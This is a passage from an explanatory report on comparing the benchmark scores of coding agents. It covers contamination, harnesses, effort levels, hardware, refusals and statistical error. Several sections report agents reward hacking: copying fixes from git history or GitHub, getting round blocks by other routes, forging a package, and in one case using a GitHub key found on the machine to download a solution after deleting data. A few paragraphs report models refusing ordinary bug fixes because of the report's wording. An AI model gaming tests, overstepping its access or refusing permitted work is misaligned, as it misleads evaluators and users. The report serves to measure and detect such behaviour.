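| Only the frontier model | 66.0% | 50.0% | 16.0 |

Equal exposure shrinks the gap because the cheaper model has more failures for memory to rescue. In that case,

measured gap = (1 − c × r) × true gap

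If only the cheaper model saw the tasks, the two models' scores fall within a five-point margin for being close, even though the true gap is ten points. The cheaper model fails 50% of the tasks unaided and the frontier model fails 40%, so contamination widens the gap in this example only if the frontier model's c × r is more than 1.25 times the cheaper model's.

Two models can differ in their exposure to the benchmark. A cheaper model released after the frontier model may have trained on newer data that includes the benchmark. It may also have learned fixes from a stronger model's outputs. A larger model, however, may memorize more of its training data.

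The formula assumes that the tasks a model has seen are as hard as the rest. If the seen tasks are mostly small, well-known bugs that the model could fix anyway, memory adds less than the formula predicts. Differences in difficulty also complicate the evidence from older tests. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. They found a difference of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most and least similar to training data, but the most similar problems may also be easier.

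### How much looking up the fix matters

The effect of lookups is easier to measure than the effect of memory, because a tester can block lookups and run the same model again. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, did this with SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench that covers several programming languages. According to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Cursor deleted the git history before each attempt and blocked the internet except for sites that distribute software packages.

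On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 at max effort dropped from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The next table shows the gap between pairs of models before and after the change, with both Opus models at max effort.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Gap with lookups possible | Gap with lookups blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 | 12.4 | 19.0 |
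| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.6 | 2.8 | −4.5 |

Opus 4.6 hardly benefited from lookups, so its score barely changed and it overtook Composer 2.5. Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth place to last, and Opus 4.6 at max effort rose from fifteenth to eighth, among the 18 combinations of model and effort level that Jain lists for SWE-bench Multilingual.

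The contamination formula also works for lookups, with c as the share of tasks whose fix the agent can reach and r as the chance that the agent finds and uses it. Solving for c × r on SWE-bench Pro gives about 0.52 for Opus 4.8 and 0.45 for Composer 2.5. By this estimate, Composer was slightly less likely to pass a task through a lookup when it couldn't otherwise solve it, but it gained more points from lookups because it had more such tasks.

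Agents also look up fixes that they don't need. Cursor's auditing agent found that 63% of Opus 4.8's successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the fix, yet blocking lookups lowered the score by only 14 points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of those tasks.

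Cursor's figures may overstate the effect of cheating, because blocking the internet also stops an agent from reading documentation. The figures also depend on the prompt. Jain notes that agents tried to look up fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Cursor has an interest in these results because it promotes its own private benchmark, but they also reflect poorly on its model.

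How often agents look up answers can change completely from one model to the next. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 logs of passing attempts on five benchmarks in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. The figures below give the share of passed SWE-bench Pro tasks on which the agent deliberately cheated in at least one attempt, usually by reading the fix in the git history.

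| Model | Passed tasks with confirmed cheating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on these runs would have favored the cheaper model, much as in the example where only the cheaper model had seen the tasks. But Luo and colleagues did not give all the models the same access to the internet and git history, so Astra may have had fewer chances to cheat. For that reason, they don't attribute the drop in cheating to better behavior.

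Agents often find another route to the answer when one is blocked. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit of a set of training tasks after its developers had removed the git history. In 24 of 66 sessions, the agent fetched the project or the accepted change from GitHub. After one of Luo and colleagues' repairs, the git command no longer worked, but a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the agent's files, and the agent found it in one of seven new attempts. The researchers therefore recommend replaying the old trick after each repair and also running new attempts.

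Dan and colleagues' revised version of SWE-bench Pro is stricter than Cursor's setup. During the attempt, the agent's computer can connect only to the model. A separate clean computer then grades the patch, because some agents that couldn't download a software package had forged one on the machine where the tests would run.

### Fresh tasks

A model can't have trained on a fix that didn't exist when its training ended. SWE-rebench, a leaderboard from the cloud company Nebius, therefore regularly collects new GitHub issues and their accepted fixes, filters them, and runs every model several times on the same recent set.

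In December 2025, Gemini 3 Flash scored 57.6% on SWE-rebench, and the larger, more expensive Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.5%. Google had also reported Flash ahead of Pro on SWE-bench Verified. Because Flash still matched Pro on SWE-rebench's newer tasks, it is less likely that memorized fixes alone produced the earlier result. The 1.1-point lead means little, since it would be about half a task in a set of 47, the number SWE-rebench had used the month before.

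The leaderboard as SWE-rebench updated it in April 2026 uses 57 tasks from February. These are some of its results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% |

Flash now trailed Google's Pro tier by 9.8 points. Google had replaced the Pro model, but SWE-rebench had also changed the tasks, removed worked examples from the prompt and lifted an 80-step limit. The two tables can't show how much each change contributed.

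A model's rank can differ between an old benchmark and a fresh one for reasons other than contamination. Willison noted in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 ranked sixth on SWE-bench's own leaderboard, which uses the same system prompt for every model. It ranked second on SWE-rebench's February tasks. Contamination could explain the lower rank on SWE-bench if it helped rival models more, but the two benchmarks also use different tasks and harnesses. A convincing test would run the same models in the same harness on old and new tasks of equal difficulty.

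Fresh tasks also go out of date quickly. SWE-rebench marks a result in red if any of the tasks are older than the model's release. By that rule, the February tasks were too old for GPT-5.4, which has a March date in its name. The rule is cautious, since training data usually ends some time before release, but any model released in late 2026 would be marked red on those tasks. Tasks also become easier to find, as when Andriushchenko (2026) published 860 of SWE-rebench's tasks as a public dataset in June.

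Using recent issues doesn't stop a model from looking up the answer either, because the fix is usually already on GitHub when SWE-rebench collects the issue. SWE-rebench turns off web search in Claude Code and Codex. Web search couldn't be turned off in JetBrains' agent Junie, so SWE-rebench checked by hand that Junie's attempts had not relied on web searches beyond the original GitHub project.

### Unreleased tasks

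Keeping a benchmark private stops its files from spreading, but the answers may still be public. For example, FrontierCode's tasks are unreleased, but they come from open-source projects, and Artificial Analysis gives agents internet access during the test. An agent can therefore look for the original change on GitHub, and Artificial Analysis has to check for this.

Even private reference answers can leak through careless permissions. *SlackBench* (2026), a test of agents on shared software projects, gave its agents a GitHub access key that also opened the private repository containing the answers. In a few cases, agents copied the answers from that repository.

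Tasks with no public solution avoid most of these problems. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code that the company licensed from private businesses. The best agent, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so solving one more task on every attempt raises a model's score by ten percentage points.

Outsiders also can't inspect private tasks. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's internal benchmark, Expert-SWE. OpenAI reported scores of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't describe the tasks or give results for other companies' models. A buyer can't tell from these scores how either model compares with a cheaper one from another provider, or whether the graders work.

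One compromise is to publish only some of the tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) contains 100 tasks that working engineers wrote for existing open-source projects. Pigott released 24 with their graders and kept 76 private. Researchers can check the public tasks for flaws and, once models have had time to train on them, compare scores on the public and private tasks. If the cheaper model gained much more than the frontier model on the public tasks but not on the private ones, contamination would be a likely cause.

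### Rewritten tasks

Rewording a task makes it harder for a model to recognize the published text. For the revised SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues reworded unclear instructions, then had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, solve each reworded task using only the new text. They acknowledge that this doesn't protect against memorization, because the projects and their fixes are older than the models.

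In OpenAI's probe, Gemini 3 Flash recalled a fix when given only a task ID, and GPT-5.2 recalled one when given only part of a sentence. Rewording an issue may not prevent this, because the new version still points to the same function in the same project.

Changing what the program has to do would make the original fix useless, but someone would then have to write and check new tests. A reworded task can differ in difficulty from the original, so a lower score isn't proof of memorization. No model's score collapsed on the shortened tasks that Kim, Gwon and colleagues tested, as it might have if the model had depended heavily on the original wording.

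### Checking the agents' logs

Testers can also let agents use the internet and check afterwards for copied answers. This is a check for reward hacking, which in coding tests means passing a task without showing the ability it is meant to measure. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* explains how the firm runs this check on two benchmarks.

For FrontierCode, a program first scans each attempt's log for a list of warning signs. An attempt scores zero if it opened the original accepted change or downloaded the project's own solution. If a passing attempt shows a less certain sign, such as using a copy of the project on another site, Claude Opus 5.5 reviews the evidence and can also set the score to zero.

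For Terminal-Bench 4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 reads the full log of every passing attempt, along with the tests and the reference solution. An agent may install packages and read documentation. It may also search for the answer, as long as it finds nothing and then solves the task itself. If it gets the solution or expected output from outside, it scores zero, even if it also did real work.

Logs can be hard to interpret. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding model, instructs its judge to treat reading a project's past changes as normal debugging and reading the future fix as cheating. The same command can display both, and the instructions call this the most common source of false alarms. When Luo and colleagues tested their own judging system, two of them labeled 39 logs independently and agreed on 31. The system matched their labels on all 31, but that result leaves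 out the eight disputed logs, which would have been the hardest test.

A low rate of cheating can still affect a close comparison. *K2-Horizon* (2026) applied Artificial Analysis' method to its own model, and the judge flagged 24 of 500 passing attempts (4.8%), which came from 10 of the 89 tasks. In one attempt, the agent was supposed to recover data from a database but accidentally deleted it, then found a GitHub access key on the machine and used it to download the benchmark's solution.

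To measure the gap in coding ability between two models, a tester should rerun both with lookups blocked rather than score lookups as zero. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro with lookups allowed and 73.0% with them blocked. If Cursor had instead given zero to the 63% of successful attempts that retrieved a fix, the score would have fallen to about 32%. Scoring lookups as zero makes the result depend on how readily a model copies as well as how well it codes, so two models with the same ability could get very different scores. The tester should report the rate of copying separately, especially for buyers who need an agent to stay within its instructions.

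Log checks are weakest at detecting memorized fixes. An agent that remembers a fix can open the right file, change the right line and finish without visiting any websites, so its log may look the same as that of an agent that understood the bug immediately.

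## Giving both models the same conditions

Even when neither model can look up the answers, the two may have run in different harnesses, at different effort levels or on different machines. Changing any one of these can change the same model's score by several points. As with contamination, the gap between the models changes when their scores change by different amounts.

### A shared harness or each model's own

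The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, tests all models on SWE-bench Pro in one harness, Terminus-2, which gives the agent a command line and no special tools. CAIS chose a uniform setup over developers' own harnesses to make the comparison fair, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In a shared harness, a provider can't raise its model's score by building better software around it. SWE-bench's bash-only leaderboard also uses a shared harness, mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is the command line.

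A plain harness doesn't suit every model equally, though. To check its setup, CAIS also ran three OpenAI models in Codex, all at xhigh effort:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | OpenAI's published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Codex added 4.2 points to GPT-5.4's score and 12.4 to GPT-5.4 mini's, so the gap between them fell from 12.2 points to 4.0. The smaller gap is the relevant one for a customer who plans to use the models in Codex, while a developer building a tool around a bare command line should expect something nearer 12.2.

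CAIS doesn't explain why the smaller models lost more in Terminus-2, but OpenAI may have trained them to use Codex's tools. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on work done in one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

The alternative is to run each model in the harness where it does best, which shows what customers can get from it. Moonshot AI took roughly this approach when it released Kimi K3. As msukhareva notes in the newsletter *AI Realist*, Moonshot ran K3 in its own harness and listed its rivals' best scores from any harness. K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Moonshot's harness and 85.0% when Artificial Analysis ran it in a different one.

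A provider's own harness isn't always the best one for its model. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on three benchmarks, running each model in its provider's harness (Claude Code for Opus 5, Codex for Astra) and in four others that accept any model. Opus 5 scored highest in Claude Code on two of the benchmarks, while Astra didn't score highest in Codex on any of them.

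### How far a harness can move a gap

Several other 2026 studies ran the same models in more than one harness. Liu and Han tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models on 50 command-line tasks, and Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, compared two on 80 private tasks. Each gap below is the first-named model's score minus the second's, calculated from the scores in each study.

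| Study | Models compared | Gap in each harness |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini | Terminus-2 12.2, Codex 4.0 |
| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | PI 30.2, DeepSeek Harness 17.5, openJiuwen 12.7, OpenHands −7.9 |
| Liu and Han, first run on the 447 easier tasks | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B | OpenCode 12.8, Claude Code 4.5, mini-SWE-agent 3.4 |
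| Vats and Golev | Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 | Goose 10, OpenCode 4, OpenHands 4 |
| Arjmandi | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Each provider's own 6.8, a shared one 4.4 |

With a five-point margin, whether the two models count as close depends on the harness in four of these five comparisons. In the other, Astra and Opus 5 are more than five points apart in every shared harness, but the leader changes with the harness. When each model runs in its best harness, Astra leads by only 3.2 points.

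Li and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out why. PI's command line has no default time limit, so a command that never finishes can hold up the agent until the whole task times out. This happened in 34 runs on two of the benchmarks. Astra sets its own time limits on most of its commands in PI, so it rarely relies on the harness for one.

In one task, the agent had to move text in an image. Kimi K3 made the same mistake in two harnesses, leaving an image editor waiting for input. In openJiuwen, the command timed out after five minutes. K3 then worked out the cause and passed. In PI, the command never returned, and K3 failed when the 40-minute limit ran out.

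The large effect in Liu and Han's results also has a likely mechanical cause. When one of Qwen3.8-27B's responses reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended because a response reached the limit, and all but one failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, but this improvement could be due to chance.

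A harness that is poorly connected to the benchmark can lower scores far more. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports substantial differences between harnesses running the same model. Liu and Han point out that one harness in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

Most harness effects are smaller. On their 447 easier tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve harness comparisons. Changing the harness altered about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same harness. On a set of AI research tasks, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found the same ranking of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 in all three of its harness setups.

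Li and colleagues ran each task only once, so chance explains some of the variation in their results. But Opus 5 solved 36 of 63 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in PI, and a difference of 17 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Nobody can tell in advance which models will underperform in a given harness, so a careful tester runs both models in a shared harness and then runs each in its own. If the gap stays within the margin both times, the harness probably isn't why the models look close. When both models come from the same company, that company's harness can be the shared one, and a plain harness such as mini-SWE-agent can be the second test.

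### Reasoning effort

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. OpenCode* gives scores for Fable 5.2 at all five effort levels and for two cheaper Anthropic models at max effort. All the runs below used Claude Code. The index is the average of FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and a set of questions about code.

| Model and effort | Index | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Average time per task |
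|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, low | 48 | 31 | 53 | 13 minutes |
| Fable 5.2, medium | 53 | 36 | 60 | 15 minutes |
| Fable 5.2, high | 58 | 49 | 64 | 31 minutes |
| Fable 5.2, xhigh | 58 | 49 | 64 | 53 minutes |
| Fable 5.2, max | 56 | 44 | 63 | 2.2 hours |
| Opus 5.5, max | 58 | 44 | 65 | 1.1 hours |
| Sonnet 5.5, max | 56 | 39 | 66 | 1.4 hours |

More effort helps Fable up to the high setting, but going from high to max lowers its FrontierCode score by five points. Fable ties Opus on FrontierCode when both models run at max, but leads by five points when Fable runs at high. On the whole index, Fable trails Sonnet by eight points at low, leads by two at high, and ties at max.

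The table doesn't show why max effort hurts performance. Running out of time is one possibility, since Artificial Analysis gives zero to any attempt that exceeds the task's time limit. FrontierCode also penalizes patches that change more than they should, and an agent that works longer has more chances to make unnecessary changes.

Two models set to "high" may do different amounts of thinking, because each provider defines its own levels. Li and colleagues warn that even one model's "high" may allow different amounts in different harnesses. Liu and Han found that the effect of thinking on a model's score can also depend on the harness. Turning thinking off for a small Qwen model lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but slightly raised it in Claude Code and OpenCode, though on only 45 tasks.

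Another approach is to compare the models with each at its best effort level, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* does in its chart. This requires testing both models at every level. The table has only one level for Opus and Sonnet, so their best scores may be higher than those listed. Buyers may prefer to compare the models at equal cost, since higher effort usually costs more.

Launch tables often mix effort levels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports most Mythos results at max effort, but uses xhigh for all models on FrontierCode. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it compares the Claude models at high effort with GPT-5.5 at xhigh.

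A lead is much more convincing if it holds at every combination of effort levels. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 at medium effort beat every other model it compared on FrontierCode, whatever effort level the other model used. The other models' settings therefore can't explain Fable 5's lead, although a higher setting for Fable 5 could widen it.

### Hardware and time limits

A coding agent installs software and runs programs and tests, so the computer it works on can affect its results. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured this effect by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same.

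The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. One setting guarantees the container a minimum amount of memory, and another sets the amount at which the system shuts it down. In the strictest setup, both equaled the benchmark's recommended amount, so even a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts in this setup. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut this to 2.1%, and removing the limit cut it to 0.5%.

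The score didn't change in step with the error rate. Going from the strictest setup to three times the resources changed the score no more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the resource limit then raised it by almost four points, for a total rise of six points from the strictest setup.

The extra memory let agents use methods that would otherwise have crashed. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. A tight limit therefore causes only the first group to fail, even when all the models run on identical machines.

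Running the models on unequal machines can distort the comparison more. Suppose the frontier model's true lead is four points and generous resources add six points to either model's score. If only the frontier model gets them, its measured lead is ten points, and if only the cheaper model does, the cheaper model appears to lead by two. The machines can differ when a provider tests its own model and copies a rival's score from a leaderboard.

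The effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, giving agents five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Segato advises readers to be skeptical of leads below three points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Claims that two models are close call for the same caution, because if the setups differ, the true gap could be six points when the measured gap is three.

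Time limits can also favor one model. In Arjmandi's study, 22 of the 81 runs stopped by the time limit had already produced a patch that passed the tests. These runs count as successes if the tester grades the saved work, but not if every timed-out run gets zero. Cheaper models aren't necessarily faster. In Artificial Analysis' results, Sonnet 5.5 at max takes 1.4 hours per task on average and Fable 5.2 at high takes 31 minutes, so a strict one-hour limit would probably lower Sonnet's score more.

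The harness can waste some of the time allowed for a task. Anthropic stopped using Terminus-2 for Terminal-Bench because, at xhigh effort, it caused 2.7 times as many timeouts as mini-SWE-agent. The extra timeouts came from the way Terminus-2 waits for commands to finish. CAIS used the same harness for SWE-bench Pro and gave each task 100 minutes, eight processors and 16 gigabytes of memory.

Technical problems can remove tasks from a test. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models. A model that solves 70% of those 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500, depending on how many of the missing 23 it could solve. A comparison of two models' scores should therefore include only tasks that both attempted.

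### Refusals and fallback models

Some coding benchmarks include security work, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, which a model or its provider may refuse to do. Artificial Analysis calls an attempt "blocked" if the refusal ends it, and scores it zero. If the provider's safety system caused the block, the firm retries up to ten times before scoring it zero. If the agent instead switches to another model, often a weaker one, the firm calls this a "fallback" and grades the finished work as usual.

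Refusals can lower a model's score by at most the share of its attempts that they blocked. If the frontier model leads by three points and refusals blocked 2% of its attempts, its lead without refusals would be at most five points, assuming none of the cheaper model's attempts were blocked. Fallbacks are harder to interpret because the final score includes another model's work.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are a clear example of the effect because they share the same underlying weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Mythos 5 is available to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that check for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's tests, triggering these safeguards switched the rest of the task to Opus 4.8.

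| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 80.3% | 95.5% |
| Fable 5 | 84.3% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | 69.2% | 88.6% |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 score almost the same on the two sets of bug fixes, but they are 3.7 points apart on Terminal-Bench, where 20.9% of Fable's attempts fell back to Opus. If "close" means within five points, Opus 4.8 is close to Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench (1.6 points behind) but not to Mythos 5 (5.3 points behind).

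When the fallback model is also the cheaper model in the comparison, some shrinkage of the gap is inevitable. If Opus did as well on the tasks it took over as on those it started itself, they would add nothing to the gap. If Mythos's lead were also the same on every kind of task, Fable's lead over Opus would be

(1 − 0.209) × 5.3 = 4.2 points

The actual lead was only 1.6. Mythos may have its biggest advantage on the tasks that trigger the safeguards, or Opus may do worse when it takes over half-finished work. Chance could also explain part of the difference.

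If Anthropic had given zero to the 20.9% of attempts that triggered a fallback, Fable's score would have been between 63.4% (if all of those attempts had passed with the fallback) and 79.1% (if every other attempt had passed). The two models would then have been at least 8.9 points apart, despite having the same weights. This matters to developers because Anthropic's standard programming interface blocks requests that would trigger the fallback unless developers turn it on themselves.

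A buyer should therefore use Fable's score, measured with the fallback setting they plan to use. Someone assessing what the weights could do if the safeguards failed should use Mythos's score. For some tasks, only Mythos has a score. For example, Anthropic didn't report one for Fable on ProgramBench, where the agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the safeguards block that kind of work.

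Refusals can also affect ordinary repairs. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for building websites, found that Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task worded like a security tester's report. Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the same report. In August, Ruby on Rails reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash had refused to fix a faulty web redirect on the same benchmark because of the bug report's wording. The benchmark had 63 attempts, so refusing all three attempts at one task lowered a model's score by 4.8 points, almost all of a five-point margin.

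### What a published comparison should state

A reader can judge whether a comparison is fair only if the tester gives these details for both models:

| Condition | Details to give for each model |
|---|---|
| Harness | Name, version and changed settings, including the maximum response length |
| Effort | The level used and any other levels tested |
| Computer | Processors, guaranteed memory and the amount at which the system ends the attempt |
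| Time | Limits per task and per command, and how the tester grades unfinished attempts |
| Internet | Which sites the agent can reach |
| Tasks | How many ran, how many attempts each had, and what happened after a crash |
| Refusals | The shares of blocked and fallback attempts, and the name of the fallback model |

Anthropic gives most of these details for its Terminal-Bench 2.1 results. Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 all ran in mini-SWE-agent at high effort, with five attempts at each of the 89 tasks. Anthropic also states the time and memory limits and Fable's fallback rate. The three models therefore ran under reasonably similar conditions, apart from the fallbacks.

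The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less certain. Anthropic's summary table lists that model's score in Codex, 83.4%, which puts Fable 5 ahead by 0.9 points. Anthropic also ran GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent on its own computers and got 83%, which makes Fable's lead 1.3 points. The maintainers of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard used the same harness and effort level but got 81%, which makes the lead 3.3 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's leaderboard score, 70.7%, was obtained with Google's own harness, so its 13.6-point gap to Fable 5 reflects differences in both model and harness.

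## Random variation and the test for being close enough

The two-point difference between Anthropic's and the Terminal-Bench maintainers' scores for GPT-5.5 could come from different hardware or from chance. A tester who finds a four-point gap between two models needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

The rest of this section uses an invented example in which a company wants to replace a frontier model with a cheaper one for routine changes to its software. The company collects 150 recent tasks from its own code, 15 from each of ten repositories, and runs both models in the same harness. Before the trial, the team plans five attempts per task with each model and decides that it can accept a cheaper model that solves up to eight fewer tasks per hundred, so its margin is eight percentage points.

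### Two sources of chance

The score depends partly on which 150 tasks of this kind the team happened to draw and partly on how each attempt happened to go.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much attempts vary. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. For example, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness scored from 21.4% to 26.4%.

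Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most likely token and give the same output every time, but the scores still varied. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the calculations can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling.

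Such a tiny difference can decide whether an attempt succeeds. In one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file for the relevant code, while the other searched the whole directory. The run that searched a single file put its new method in the wrong place and failed, while the other found the right place and passed.

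Lowering the temperature can also change the agent's average score. DeepSWE-Preview, a model unrelated to Datacurve's benchmark of the same name, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero in the same harness. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

Miller treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. With n tasks and K attempts at each,

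variance of the score = (V_task + V_attempt / K) / n

V_task measures how much the chance of success varies between tasks, and V_attempt measures how much results vary between attempts at the same task. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on all tasks of that kind.

The results for DeepSWE-Preview in R2E-Gym show how much error comes from variation between attempts and how much from the choice of tasks. The model averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The standard error of a single run on 500 tasks is √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or 2.1 points. Variances add, so the choice of tasks must also contribute about 1.5 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the error from attempts to 0.5 points but leaves the error from the choice of tasks at 1.5, for a total of 1.6.

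Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference between agents takes about nine runs of each, and a one-point difference about 36. That many runs are enough to find out which agent is better on the benchmark's 500 tasks. Repeating those tasks can't remove the uncertainty about how the agents compare on other tasks, which matters to a buyer whose future work isn't in the benchmark.

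*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied a single task, in which agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. It ran each of three harnesses 52 times with GLM-5.3 and 52 times with the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. The larger model did better on average by about seven standard errors, so the difference was clearly real. Yet in a comparison of one run from each model, the smaller model would have won 28% of the time.

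### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Two measures show how much an agent depends on luck. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. With N tasks, R runs and c_i successes on task i, the estimates are

pass@k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − C(R − c_i, k) / C(R, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) × Σ [C(c_i, k) / C(R, k)]

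C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. Suppose an agent solves a task in six of ten runs. Any five of the ten runs include at least one success, because only four failed, so the task adds 1 to the sum for pass@5. Six of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only successes, so the task adds 0.024 to the sum for pass^5.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
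|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral 2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

DeepSWE-Preview solved more than half the tasks at least once in five tries, but it solved less than a sixth of the tasks in all five. The higher figure matters to someone who checks results and reruns failures, and the lower one to someone who leaves the agent unattended.

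If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) found the same pattern in four other sets of coding attempts. In each, differences between tasks accounted for at least 71% of the variation in results.

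Even so, two runs of the same agent often produce different results on the same task. The spread between runs implies that two runs of DeepSWE-Preview in R2E-Gym would differ on roughly 23% of tasks, and two runs of Devstral 2 in nano-agent on roughly 12%. When each model gets only one attempt per task, two models can therefore differ on 20% of tasks mostly by luck, so a difference of that size doesn't show that they are good at different things.

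### Comparing the models task by task

These are the results of the company's first attempt at each task:

| | Cheaper model solves | Cheaper model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model solves | 78 | 18 | 96 |
| Frontier model fails | 12 | 42 | 54 |
| Total | 90 | 60 | 150 |

The frontier model scores 64% and the cheaper one 60%, a gap of four points. On 30 of the 150 tasks, one model succeeds and the other fails, so the discordance d is 0.20.

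Someone who knew only the two scores would have to combine their separate standard errors, which gives 5.6 points for the gap. But both models faced the same tasks, and an unusually hard set lowers both scores without changing the gap much. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at the difference on each task:

standard error of the gap = √((d − gap²) / n) = √((0.20 − 0.04²) / 150) = 3.6 points

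The 95% confidence interval, which is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −3.1 to 11.1 points. Without pairing, it would run from −7.0 to 15.0, and the team would need more than twice as many tasks for the same precision. Miller calls the gain from pairing "free", but pairing requires results for each task, and launch announcements often give only totals.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether a paired difference could be luck. It ignores tasks that both models solve or both fail. If the models are equally good, each of the other 30 tasks is as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. Kübler and colleagues describe the test's original formula:

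(18 − 12)² / (18 + 12) = 1.2

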